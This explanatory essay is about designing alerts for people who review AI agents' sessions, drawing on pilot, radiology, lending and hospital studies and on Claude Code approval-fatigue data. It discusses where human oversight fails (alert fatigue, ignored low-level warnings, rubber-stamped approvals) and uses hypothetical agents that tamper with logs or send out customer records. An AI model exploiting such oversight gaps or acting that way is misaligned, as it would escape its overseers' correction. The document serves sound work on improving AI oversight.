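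Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that recommended a response. According to *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), a review of the wider project, each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator: eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The displays were right 70% of the time.

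The status display was a classification alert, because the location it named ("wing" or "tailplane") identified the kind of icing problem. The experiment therefore compares classification alerts with recommendation alerts.

When the information was accurate, both displays improved the pilots' handling of the ice. When it was wrong, both groups did worse than the pilots who had no aid, and wrong commands did more harm than wrong status information. The harm was also greater when the icing conditions were unfamiliar. Bragg and colleagues give one set of stall rates, which does not separate the two displays:

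| Information | Stall rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

If these rates held for all the approaches, an aid that was right 70% of the time would have produced an average stall rate of

0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% ≈ 39%

That is higher than the 30% for pilots without an aid. On the same figures, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time for pilots using it to do as well as those without one. The 83% figure isn't a general rule, because pilots who knew that an aid was more accurate might follow its mistakes more readily.

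Wrong commands may have done more harm because they skipped a step at which the pilot could have noticed the error. A pilot who reads "tailplane" can ask whether the aircraft is behaving as if its tailplane is iced, while one who receives only an instruction first has to work out what problem it is meant to solve. Checking is hard in either case, since pilots can't see the tailplane from the cockpit. Bragg and colleagues report a survey of 386 regional airline pilots in which 93% said they mainly detected ice by looking for it.

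The gap between the two formats could be larger for alerts about AI agents. A pilot who knows where the ice is has little left to decide, but a reviewer who reads "Possible log tampering" could still question the engineer, restore the files, pause the agent or close the alert. A recommendation would therefore replace more of the reviewer's own decision-making than the command display did for the pilots.

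Crocoll and Coury (1990) made a similar comparison in an earlier experiment, using a simulated air-defence task. Some participants received the software's assessment of an aircraft's identity, and others received a recommendation about what to do. Both kinds of help improved performance when they were accurate. When the software was wrong, performance fell least among participants who had seen only its assessment.

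### What happens when people have to take over

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) did a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, including the pilot and aircraft-identification studies, to see what happens as software does more of a task. They ranked the versions of the software in each experiment by degree of automation. A version ranked higher if it handled a later stage of the task, such as choosing an action, or left the person less to do within a stage.

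For each experiment, they calculated a correlation called Kendall's tau. It is 1 if a measure rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and 0 if there is no overall trend.

| Measure | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing and what it will do next) | −0.29 |

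More automation generally helped people while it worked and hurt them when they had to manage without it. The measured benefit partly reflects having any help at all, since working unaided counted as the lowest degree of automation. Harm was most likely when software went from analysing information to selecting an action, which is also what separates a classification alert from an action recommendation.

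The second row describes people doing the task manually after the automation broke down completely, not people responding to bad advice. The pilot study contributed only to the first row, with a tau of 1 because accurate commands produced better results than accurate status information. The −0.34 therefore does not include the stalls that followed inaccurate information. It is closer to the situation of the chess players, who had to find their own moves after the software had given them one.

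Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how well people performed when they took over. Performance fell with more automation in five, showed no trend in two, and rose in two, though only marginally in one of those. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the criteria for choosing the 18 studies reasonable, but their doubts about complex systems apply to these results too, because they think such systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that can't be deduced from simpler cases. They would rather derive design principles from observing complex systems directly. Large groups of interacting AI agents might well be complex in this sense.

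### When is a recommendation worth the risk?

Suppose that, when the software is right, people make g percentage points fewer errors with a recommendation than with a classification. When it is wrong, they make l points more. If the software is right in a proportion p of cases, recommendations produce fewer errors overall when

p × g > (1 − p) × l

which is the same as

p > l / (g + l)

For example, if a correct recommendation prevents an extra 5 errors per 100 cases and a wrong one causes an extra 20, the software has to be right more than 80% of the time. If each error caused by bad advice is ten times as harmful as other errors, the extra 20 count as 200 and the threshold rises to about 98%.

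Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Their standard is stricter than the formula's, but the two are close when one bad decision can cause a disaster.

Only about one in ten alerts from the monitor in the earlier example was correct, so the alert "Pause the agent" would make sense only if pausing did almost no harm and a missed attack could be catastrophic. Otherwise, it would be better to point the reviewer to the relevant step.

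Time pressure strengthens the case for recommendations. Poulidis and colleagues give the example of a pilot who has to change course at once to avoid a collision. Bragg and colleagues also say that command displays may be preferable for an urgent problem such as a stall, even though some commands will be wrong. They think a status display may be better if the pilot has more time or if a wrong action would have very severe consequences.

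Severe problems vary in urgency. If an agent is about to send customer records to an outside server, a reviewer may have seconds to stop it. If the agent finished an hour ago, investigators may need to act soon, but they can spend a few minutes reading the transcript without letting the agent do more damage. Software that can pause a session on its own also gives the reviewer time to think, though it interrupts some harmless work. The reviewer would then decide whether to let the agent continue, and an explanation of what the monitor found might help her more than another instruction.

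Expertise and time pressure can favor different alert formats. An expert may need only an attention alert if she has time to act on it, but Poulidis and colleagues suggest that people who are tired or rushed may do better with a reliable recommendation. A novice may need more guidance even when there is plenty of time, but is also less likely to notice when that guidance is wrong. Similarly, bad information was more harmful to pilots in unfamiliar icing conditions.

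### Attention against classification

The three experiments compared these formats:

| Experiment | Attention alert | Classification alert | Action recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players | "This move is critical" | Not tested | The best move |
| Pilots | Not tested | Where the ice is | How to respond |
| People identifying aircraft | Not tested | What the aircraft is | What to do about it |

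None of these studies compares an attention alert with a classification alert, and none of the participants were overseeing AI agents, so combining the rows would not show that either format works better. Recommendations gave the larger overall benefit in the chess experiment, where the software was almost always right, while commands did the most harm in the pilot experiment, where the information was often wrong. Accuracy alone could explain much of the difference in results.

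The meta-analysis doesn't show which format works better either, because it ranks software by stages of automation, which do not cleanly separate the two formats. Bragg and colleagues describe a cockpit design with a strip of light that crosses the pilot's view and extends around the affected instrument. This strip is close to an attention alert, but the experiment did not compare it with the status display.

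Comparing separate radiology studies would have the same problem. The Italian radiologists saw marks on the image, while the Warwick students read messages about the whole image. The studies also differed in the participants' training, the difficulty of the cases and the accuracy of the software, so any difference in their results could have several causes.

A better experiment would show every reader the same scans with the same regions marked, and add a diagnosis to each mark for half of the readers. For AI agents, four groups of reviewers could judge the same flagged sessions:

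| | No category | Category |
|---|---|---|
| No step | "Unusual session" | "Possible log tampering" |
| Step | "Review step 41" | "Step 41: possible log tampering" |

The two alerts in the bottom row differ only in the category, so comparing them would isolate its effect. Comparing the alerts in the top row would show whether the category helps or harms more when the reviewer has to find the relevant step herself.

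None of the reviewers should know what the monitor looks for, because those whose alerts give only the step could then guess the type of problem. Some sessions should also include alerts that flag the right step but name the wrong problem. If the agent had deleted the logs at step 41 by accident, a reviewer told only to look there might recognise the accident, while one told to expect tampering might spend her time looking for a motive.

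## How should an alert show how certain it is?

Suppose the monitor in the log case gives every session a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alert when the score is above 0.5. The alert "Step 41: possible log tampering" then looks the same whether the score was 0.55 or 0.95. Designers could instead show the score or sort alerts into a few levels of likelihood. The evidence on this choice comes from laboratory tasks, radiology and lending, not from people overseeing AI agents.

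### What a yes-or-no alert leaves out

If the scores are calibrated, 55% of the sessions scored 0.55 are real problems, as are 95% of those scored 0.95. Suppose a queue holds 100 alerts at each score, and the reviewers have time to read 100. If they can see the scores, they read the alerts scored 0.95 and find 95 problems. If all the alerts look alike, they choose at random and find about 75.

The score also affects what a reviewer should conclude from her own reading. Suppose she discovers that the disk was full, and judges this to be four times as likely in a harmless session as in a harmful one. Her discovery divides the odds of tampering by four:

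| What she sees | Probability of tampering before her discovery | After it |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 0.55 | 55% | 23% |
| A score of 0.95 | 95% | 83% |
| An alert without a score | 75% (the average) | 43% |

If she closes any alert below 50%, she would close both cases without the scores, but with them she would pursue only the second. The calculation assumes that the monitor hadn't already accounted for the full disk.

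A score of 0.95 doesn't always mean a 95% probability of harm. Suppose researchers trained a probe on equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions, and its scores were calibrated for that mixture. In a queue where only 0.5% of sessions are harmful, a session scored 0.95 would have about a 9% chance of being harmful. An alert that displayed "95%" would badly mislead the reviewer, so a plain "Review step 41" would be safer.

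### Graded marks on an image

In 2016 Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe compared graded marks with yes-or-no marks in an artificial search task. People without medical training looked at six patches of coloured dots, picked the one that leaned most towards red, then rated how likely it was to be a target. One version of the software put a grey ring around any patch that scored above a threshold. Another put a turquoise ring around every patch, with a stronger colour for a higher score.

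The 15 people in the first experiment distinguished targets from non-targets better with graded rings, and took no longer. The advantage was weaker in a second experiment with 12 people. Graded rings beat yes-or-no rings that used a lenient threshold, but their advantage over rings with a stricter threshold was not statistically significant. The pattern was similar whether half or a tenth of the displays contained a target, but people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, whichever kind of ring they used.

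A third experiment suggests that most of the benefit comes from grading the suspicious items. People did better when the software used shades of blue to grade only the items above the threshold than when it used yes-or-no marks. Grading the unlikely items as well did not reliably improve results further. A monitor could therefore show a likelihood only on the sessions it flags.

The improvements were small, and the task favoured the software. The software's signal was independent of the colours people could see, so it always gave them new information. A monitor that reads the same transcript as the reviewer gives the reviewer less new information.

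In the British breast-screening study, larger marks meant a higher likelihood of cancer. Gilbert and colleagues counted how often experienced readers who saw these marks recalled women for more tests. The table includes cancer cases only if a mark was on the cancer itself.

| Mark | Size | Women without cancer recalled | Women with cancer recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcifications | Small | 2 of 72 (3%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
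| | Large | 5 of 11 (45%) | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| Mass | Small | 14 of 275 (5%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| | Large | 19 of 197 (10%) | 49 of 52 (94%) |

Readers recalled women more often when the marks were larger, except for cancers marked as calcifications. This held for women without cancer too, so if the size of the marks influenced readers, some of that influence was harmful. But the software probably gave its largest marks to the areas that looked worst, and readers might have recalled those women anyway. The study had no group that saw the same marks at a single size, so it can't separate the two explanations.

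### Alarms with more than two levels

A likelihood alarm uses different signals for different probabilities, such as yellow for a possible fault and red for a probable one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested these alarms on people who did a tracking task while judging whether a set of numbers contained a signal. They concluded that likelihood alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their load. The experiment had only four participants, and likelihood alarms did better than ordinary ones only when the workload was high.

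Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger test, published in 2014, with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals while also deciding whether to "repair" each container that a quality-control system flagged. Some had an ordinary red alarm, which was right 43% of the time. Others had an alarm that split the same alerts into red alarms, which were right 88% of the time, and warnings, which were right 29% of the time.

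In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014), people responded to about 70% of the ordinary alarms. People with the split version responded to 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the warnings, or 47% of all alerts. Splitting the alarms therefore made people ignore more alerts overall, but the ones they ignored were mostly false. Some participants could check an alert by opening a picture of the container. This reduced errors with both systems, but only the people with ordinary alarms fell behind on their orders as a result.

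Wiczorek and colleagues then gave 44 students either an ordinary alarm, a three-level system or a four-level system, each with no alert as its lowest level. All three systems flagged the same 68 of every 100 containers, and the students knew how often each colour was right. The last two rows show expected errors, which can be calculated from the response counts because the students had no other evidence about the containers.

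| | Ordinary alarm | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red: share right | 43% | 88% | 88% |
| Red: responses | 38 of 68 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Amber: share right | n/a | n/a | 50% |
| Amber: responses | n/a | n/a | 12 of 18 |
| Yellow: share right | n/a | 29% | 18% |
| Yellow: responses | n/a | 12 of 52 | 1 of 34 |
| Expected unnecessary repairs | 22 | 10 | 9 |
| Expected faults ignored | 13 | 12 | 9 |

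The students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with the ordinary alarm, and fewer still with four. They improved by making fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faults they ignored did not differ significantly between the systems.

The fourth level shouldn't have helped a perfect decision-maker. Students lost the same number of points for either kind of error, so the best policy was to repair a container only if it was more likely than not to be faulty. A container with an amber alert was as likely to be faulty as not, and someone who followed this policy would make about 17 errors with either graded system. The fourth level may have helped the students because it made the yellow alerts easy to dismiss.

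Wiczorek and colleagues suspect that the students treated the four levels as two, handling yellow like green and responding to most amber and red alerts. If so, an ordinary alarm that sounded only for the 34 amber and red cases might have worked just as well. It would have been right about 68% of the time.

Overseers may not want reviewers to dismiss the lowest level so readily. If an 18% chance of data theft is worth investigating, a yellow label that people treat as "safe" makes oversight worse. Hedged words may carry the same risk, as "likely" seemed to in the Warwick experiments.

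### Why hiding part of the score can help

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes replacing a continuous score with a few levels, and choosing the boundaries between them so that people who misjudge probabilities make better decisions. A person who weighs evidence perfectly loses nothing by seeing the full score, but people often weigh it badly.

Their example is a loan officer who sees an application along with software's estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay. Suppose the software has used everything in the application, so its estimate is the best available. The officer still treats her own impression of the application as separate evidence, so she counts the same information twice. The numbers below are invented, and they assume that scores above 50% average 80%.

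| Software's estimate | Effect of her impression | Her estimate if she sees the score | Her estimate if she sees only "above 50" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Halves the odds of repayment | 43%, so she refuses | 67%, so she approves |
| 95% | Divides the odds by five | 79%, so she approves | 44%, so she refuses |

Approving is the better decision in both cases. In the first, the message "above 50" helps her avoid a mistake, because it groups a weak score with stronger ones and so gives it more weight. In the second, the message hides how strong the score was, and she makes a mistake she would otherwise have avoided. Coarsening improves decisions overall if the first kind of case is common enough to outweigh the second.

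The boundary should usually go where someone who knew only the score would change her decision. If a missed problem costs M and an unnecessary intervention costs F, that point is

p = F / (F + M)

When letting a harmful agent session continue is as bad as interrupting a harmless one, p is 50%. If it were 19 times as bad, p would be 5%, and the useful message would be "above 5%".

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged simplified versions of real applications under five conditions and earned a bonus for every correct decision.

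| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and full score | 70% |
| Application and "above 30" or "below 30" | 69% |
| Application and "above 50" or "below 50" | 74% |
| Application and "above 70" or "below 70" | 67% |

The message with a boundary at 50 beat every other condition, and specialists decided about 7% faster with it than with the full score. The boundaries at 30 and 70 were no better than using no software, so the message's simplicity alone doesn't explain the result. A designer who picks round numbers for "low", "medium" and "high" could easily end up with boundaries that don't help.

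Always following the software would have produced 82% correct decisions, because the specialists had no useful information that it lacked. Coarsening is meant for settings where a person has to decide anyway. Many overseers know things that a monitor doesn't, such as whether the engineer had approved the deletion by phone. The part of the score that coarsening hides may matter more to them, as in the full-disk example.

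Coarsening the score also hasn't helped in every experiment. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found no benefit over the full score when they gave fact-checking tasks to people recruited online. The two experiments differed in their participants and tasks. When the loan specialists could choose, 69 wanted the full score, 45 a two-level message and 35 no software.

### Does it help to disclose the software's accuracy?

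An organisation could tell reviewers how accurate the monitor is in general, instead of giving a likelihood for each alert. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024) tested this on 645 people recruited online. Most of them searched 200 mammograms for cancer with the help of red boxes. The boxes marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the 12 cancers, depending on the group, and also appeared on 47 of the 188 images without cancer. Half of these groups learned their percentage in advance.

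Disclosure did not change how many cancers people missed. It made them more willing to report a cancer and, overall, lowered their ability to distinguish cancer from non-cancer (d′). False alarms rose in the groups with 33% and 67% accuracy, but not in the group with 83%.

Kunar and colleagues suggest that knowing the accuracy may have led people to trust the boxes too much, or that people who heard a low figure may have stopped using them. The second explanation fits some of the data better. When the software was 33% accurate, people who weren't told its accuracy raised fewer false alarms than people who had no software, while those who were told performed about the same as people without it. The researchers did not ask participants what they thought of the software, so it is still unclear which explanation is right.

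The kind of figure may also matter. The "83%" was the share of cancers that the software marked correctly, but someone looking at a red box needs to know how often a box is right. In that group, only 10 of 58 boxes (17%) were on a cancer. By contrast, students could apply Vicente and Matute's "20% wrong" warning directly to each recommendation, and it reduced errors in the later trials. The tasks differed too much to show that the kind of figure explains the different results. Still, an organisation that discloses a number should probably choose the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are right), measured on its own queue.

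### Radiologists who saw the software's confidence

In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) tested alerts that flagged when the software's confidence was unusually high or low. They asked 33 radiologists to judge chest X-rays for pneumonia, first alone and then with a suggestion from the software. One set of nine images included these alerts, and the other set did not.

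The alerts made no significant difference to accuracy, whether the software was right or wrong. This is weak evidence against showing confidence, because the software displayed its confidence in both sets and the alerts only emphasised it. The images were also easy, and on average the radiologists had already answered correctly in seven of the eight cases with extreme confidence, which left little to improve. Most of the eight other doctors interviewed earlier had wanted high-confidence alerts, but the 33 radiologists did not clearly prefer the version that had them.

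A larger experiment gave more than 225 radiologists AI software's probabilities for chest X-rays. Alex Moehring of Purdue University, one of the researchers, describes it in the interview *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025). The software alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not make them more accurate on average. The probabilities helped when the software was confident, particularly that a patient was healthy, but made the radiologists less accurate when it was uncertain.

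Moehring gives two reasons. The radiologists gave the software's probabilities too little weight, and they treated the software's reading as separate evidence although it came from the same X-ray. Together these errors can produce exactly the pattern he found. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 30% chance of pneumonia, that half of all patients have it, and that the software's probability is the best estimate available. She multiplies her odds by the square root of the software's odds, which gives its evidence half the weight that separate evidence would deserve:

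| Software's probability | Her estimate alone | Her estimate after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 9% |
| 40% | 30% | 26% |

The confident probability brings her much closer to the right answer. The uncertain one should have raised her estimate to 40%, but she lowers it instead, because she counts a probability below 50% as further evidence against pneumonia.

Moehring says that people in a separate fact-checking experiment also underused the software, but mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge. When the software's confidence was very high, they did worse than the software would have done alone. A clearer display of the monitor's record might help reviewers who underrate the monitor, but it would help less for those who overrate themselves.

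### Relying too little and too much at the same time

Under-use and over-reliance sound like opposites, but the same reviewer can show both. Suppose a monitor judges 90% of sessions correctly and a reviewer working alone judges 80% correctly, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, she adopts the monitor's answer half the time. Out of 100 sessions, her errors would be:

| | Working alone | Following the monitor in half of disagreements | Always following it |
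|---|---|---|---|
| 90 sessions the monitor gets right | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 sessions the monitor gets wrong | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| All 100 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

She under-uses the monitor, because she would make only 10 errors if she always followed it. She also over-relies on it, because her error rate on the sessions it gets wrong has risen from 20% to 60%. Telling her to trust the monitor more would reduce the first problem and worsen the second. If the 10 sessions the monitor gets wrong include the most dangerous ones, making fewer errors overall could still be worse.

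Showing a likelihood on each alert could ease this conflict by letting the reviewer follow the monitor when the likelihood is close to 0 or 1 and check for herself when it isn't. That works only if the monitor is less confident in the cases it gets wrong. A monitor that has never seen a particular kind of theft may give it a score of 0.02, and showing that score would give the reviewer another reason not to check.

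## When should alerts appear, and how many can a reviewer handle?

A well-worded alert with an accurate likelihood can still fail if it appears at the wrong moment or is one of hundreds. Most of the evidence on timing comes from studies of students searching mammograms, physicians ordering scans for simulated patients, and drivers watching dashcam clips. The evidence on volume comes mainly from hospital records, with some recent figures on people who approve a coding agent's actions.

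### Before or after the reviewer's own judgement

Software can show its marks from the start, only when the reviewer asks for them, or after she has recorded her own judgement. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Melina Kunar compared these options in two experiments, each with 20 students who had no training in radiology. With each display, the students judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. The software marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 20 and left 20 unmarked. It also marked 225 of the 900 images without cancer.

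| Experiment | When the marks appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From the start | 26% | 30% |
| 1 | On request | 32% | 17% |
| 2 | From the start | 29% | No significant difference |
| 2 | After the student's own judgement | 21% | No significant difference |

When students had to ask for the marks, they did so for only 34% of the images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. They therefore didn't see most of the correct marks, which explains why they missed more cancers, or most of the false marks, which explains why they raised fewer false alarms.

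Students missed fewer cancers overall when the marks appeared after they had made their own judgement. But when the mark was on the cancer, they missed 11% of cancers if the marks appeared late, compared with 6% if the marks were there from the start. Kunar suggests that a late mark is easier to disregard, and that people tend to defend an answer they have already given. A student who had just answered "absent" might dismiss a correct mark as another false one.

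The gain came mainly from cancers where the mark was in the wrong place. Kunar thinks the late mark more likely convinced students that they had missed something, so they changed their answer to "present", than prompted them to search the image again. Their second look lasted only about half a second on average, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first. Because the experiment didn't ask where the cancer was, a student who changed her answer because of a mark on healthy tissue still scored a hit. Some of the improvement may therefore have been luck, and the students' overall d′ was no better with the later marks.

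The size of the benefit also depends on how accurate the software is. Suppose that the 29% and 21% give equal weight to correctly marked, wrongly marked and unmarked cancers, as the study's statistical test did. The miss rates for the last two kinds would then average 40.5% with marks from the start and 26% with later marks. For the actual mix of 100 cancers, the expected misses would be:

From the start: 60 × 6% + 40 × 40.5% ≈ 20

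After the student's own judgement: 60 × 11% + 40 × 26% ≈ 17

On the same figures, marks from the start would lead to fewer misses if the software marked more than about three-quarters of cancers correctly.

People may also search less carefully at first if they know the software will check their work. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image on their first reading when marks would follow. But judging first gave some protection against wrong AI assessments in the legal experiments described earlier.

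An overseer can't judge thousands of sessions before learning which ones the monitor flagged, but she could open a flagged session without seeing its category, record a first judgement, and then read the full alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) similarly recommends that people working with agents record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. It also suggests letting people choose when to see the AI's output, but Kunar's first experiment suggests that they may seldom choose to look.

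### Pop-ups and notes in the display

A pop-up interrupts the reviewer, who usually has to dismiss it before she can continue. A note in the display stays next to the work until she is ready to read it.

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Alerts and Dynamically Annotated Visualizations (DAVs)* (2015) describes an experiment in which 20 physicians decided whether to order scans for 11 simulated patients. An algorithm assessed whether each scan was appropriate. Some physicians received its advice in pop-ups, and the others saw it in a graphic that stayed on the screen and varied in how strongly it advised for or against a scan. The rate of inappropriate orders was 34% with pop-ups and 18% with the graphic.

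Most of the difference arose when the algorithm's information was incomplete or wrong. *Using Visual Analytics to Support Decision-Making in High Complexity and Uncertainty Situations*, a poster by Rayo, Kowalczyk and colleagues on the same experiment, reports rates of 60% and 28% in the four scenarios of this kind. If the two groups were the same size, the rates in the other seven scenarios were about 19% and 12%. The graphic may have made it easier to see what the advice was based on, and so when to discount it.

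The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of interruption, because the pop-ups were text and the notes were visual. The poster's statistical test also treats the 220 decisions as independent, although they came from only 20 people.

Physicians tested by Wipfli et al. (2016) were more satisfied with alerts placed next to the information that had triggered them (average rating 5.32) than with alerts grouped in a table (4.37). These ratings don't measure the quality of the physicians' decisions.

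Alerts can also interrupt people who are busy with something else. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that when they opened a patient's chart with a specific goal, an alert about updating the patient's resuscitation status was not a priority. Such alerts were typically dismissed quickly. For AI agents, interrupting the reviewer makes most sense just before an irreversible step. A note beside the step would be less disruptive, but it can't help if the reviewer never opens the session.

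### Mistimed warnings and false ones

Drivers may have less than a second to respond to a hazard, so a warning can easily come too late. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) tested how much error in warnings drivers can tolerate. Young drivers in a laboratory watched dashcam clips and heard warning tones close to when a hazard appeared.

In the first experiment, 46 drivers watched clips that each contained a hazard. They located the hazard faster when they heard a tone, even if the tone came a tenth of a second after the hazard appeared. Early tones helped more. When the tone came half a second before the hazard, drivers responded an average of 77 milliseconds after the hazard appeared, compared with 289 milliseconds when the tone and hazard came at the same time.

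The second experiment, with 48 new drivers, added clips without hazards, so some tones were false alarms. The tones were right 80% of the time for one group and 50% for the other. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with tones than without, and Song and Wolfe conclude that both groups ignored the tones.

False alarms are a plausible reason, but hazards were also less common in the second experiment, and drivers already located about 93% of them correctly, which left little room for improvement. The drivers were watching the road throughout, so a tone added little to what they could see. A reviewer with a queue of agent sessions, by contrast, may have no reason to look at a session except an alert.

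### What causes alert fatigue?

A reviewer may respond less to alerts because she has learned that most are wrong, in which case the monitor needs to be more accurate. She may have too many alerts to judge properly, even if all of them deserve attention, and then she needs fewer alerts or more reviewers to share them. Or she may have seen the same message so often that she no longer takes it in, and then the fix is to remove duplicates or change how the message looks.

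Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate these causes using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The records covered more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and more than 300,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative drop in acceptance, for example from 20% to 14%. Acceptance also fell by a relative 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. Clinicians' numbers of patients and visits had no detectable effect on acceptance, so being busy did not by itself explain the lower acceptance.

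Ancker and colleagues also followed six new reminders and found no decline in acceptance over time. They cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so familiarity may reduce responses to only some kinds of alerts.

These are correlations, and the cause may partly run the other way. A reminder that a clinician dismisses may well reappear at the patient's next visit, so ignoring reminders can itself produce repeats. The researchers also used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts, so the study can't fully separate the effect of clinicians learning that alerts are often inaccurate from the effect of repetition.

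### When overriding an alert is reasonable

Hospitals often measure alert fatigue by the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss. Ancker and colleagues cite earlier research that found override rates of 49% to 96%. In their own data, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings.

Narrower alerts can have lower override rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process the drugs. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings (37%), and the rate did not change significantly between 2020 and 2024.

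Clinicians in that study seem to have overridden warnings deliberately rather than through inattention. They overrode 60% of the warnings for patients with a previous record of such painkillers, but only about 4% of the rest. They may have reasoned that a patient who had taken the drug safely before could take it again, though that could be a mistake in some cases.

An override can also postpone an action. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 60% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, and their most common reason was that they would repeat the measurement. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating overrides with fatigue or unsafe care. Similarly, an overseer of an AI system may close an alert because they found an innocent explanation.

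### Approving an agent's actions

Some AI agents ask for permission before each consequential step. Approval fatigue, the equivalent of alert fatigue for these requests, is when people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

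Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Routine approvals encourage quick, automatic judgements, and people who only approve an agent's work gradually lose track of what it is doing. They propose reserving approval for actions that need human judgement, reviewing related actions together, and giving overseers breaks and rotations. Their position paper draws on research about other kinds of automation and early work on agents, but it does not test whether the proposals improve oversight.

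Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and a user who read every one carefully might approve nearly as many, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are fatigued.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a specially built environment and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

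The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't explain why about five in six testers approved the command even early on. They may have brought a habit of approving commands from their normal work, or been less careful because the code and data weren't theirs. Anthropic published these results to support its own product, an automated check that replaces most permission requests and blocked 89% of the same commands.

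Users seem to look harder at larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of single actions. Some of those rejections may only mean that the user preferred another approach. But the figures are consistent with asking people about a whole unit of work, as long as the agent still stops before any step it can't reverse.

Users can approve actions less often without supervising less. The Singapore document cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often but also interrupt them more often.

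### How many hours would the queue take?

Suppose that the monitor in the earlier example raises 443 alerts a day. Of these, 45 are true, and the monitor misses another five harmful sessions. If a careful reading takes six minutes, the queue takes

443 × 6 / 60 ≈ 44 hours

With six hours of careful reading per person per day, the organisation would need eight reviewers.

The time each alert takes matters as much as the number of alerts. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a healthcare system where 53,106 pop-ups a month took up about 71 hours of staff time, or roughly five seconds each. At that speed, one person could clear all 443 alerts in 37 minutes, but reading an agent's transcript takes longer than five seconds.

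Now suppose the organisation has only three reviewers. They have 18 hours a day, enough for 180 alerts, and could handle the queue in several ways:

| Policy | Alerts read | Hours | Harmful sessions read, of 50 | Harmful sessions not read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything (eight reviewers) | 443 | 44 | 45 | 5 |
| Read 180 at random | 180 | 18 | 18 | 32 |
| Group similar alerts | 180 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
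| Rank by score and read the top 180 | 180 | 18 | 40 | 10 |
| Raise the threshold to leave 72 alerts | 72 | 7 | 32 | 18 |

The row for grouping assumes that 303 of the alerts fall into 20 recurring patterns, such as a nightly clean-up job that deletes files. Reviewers read two alerts from each pattern and all 140 other alerts. If ten harmful sessions are spread across different patterns, reviewers would read only one or two of them. Grouping works well when similar-looking alerts have the same explanation. It also removes the repeated alerts that were associated with lower acceptance in the New York records.

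The figures for ranking assume the same bell curves as the earlier example. Raising the threshold until only 180 alerts remained would select the same sessions as ranking, and so add the same five misses. But ranking lets reviewers read further down the list on a quiet day.

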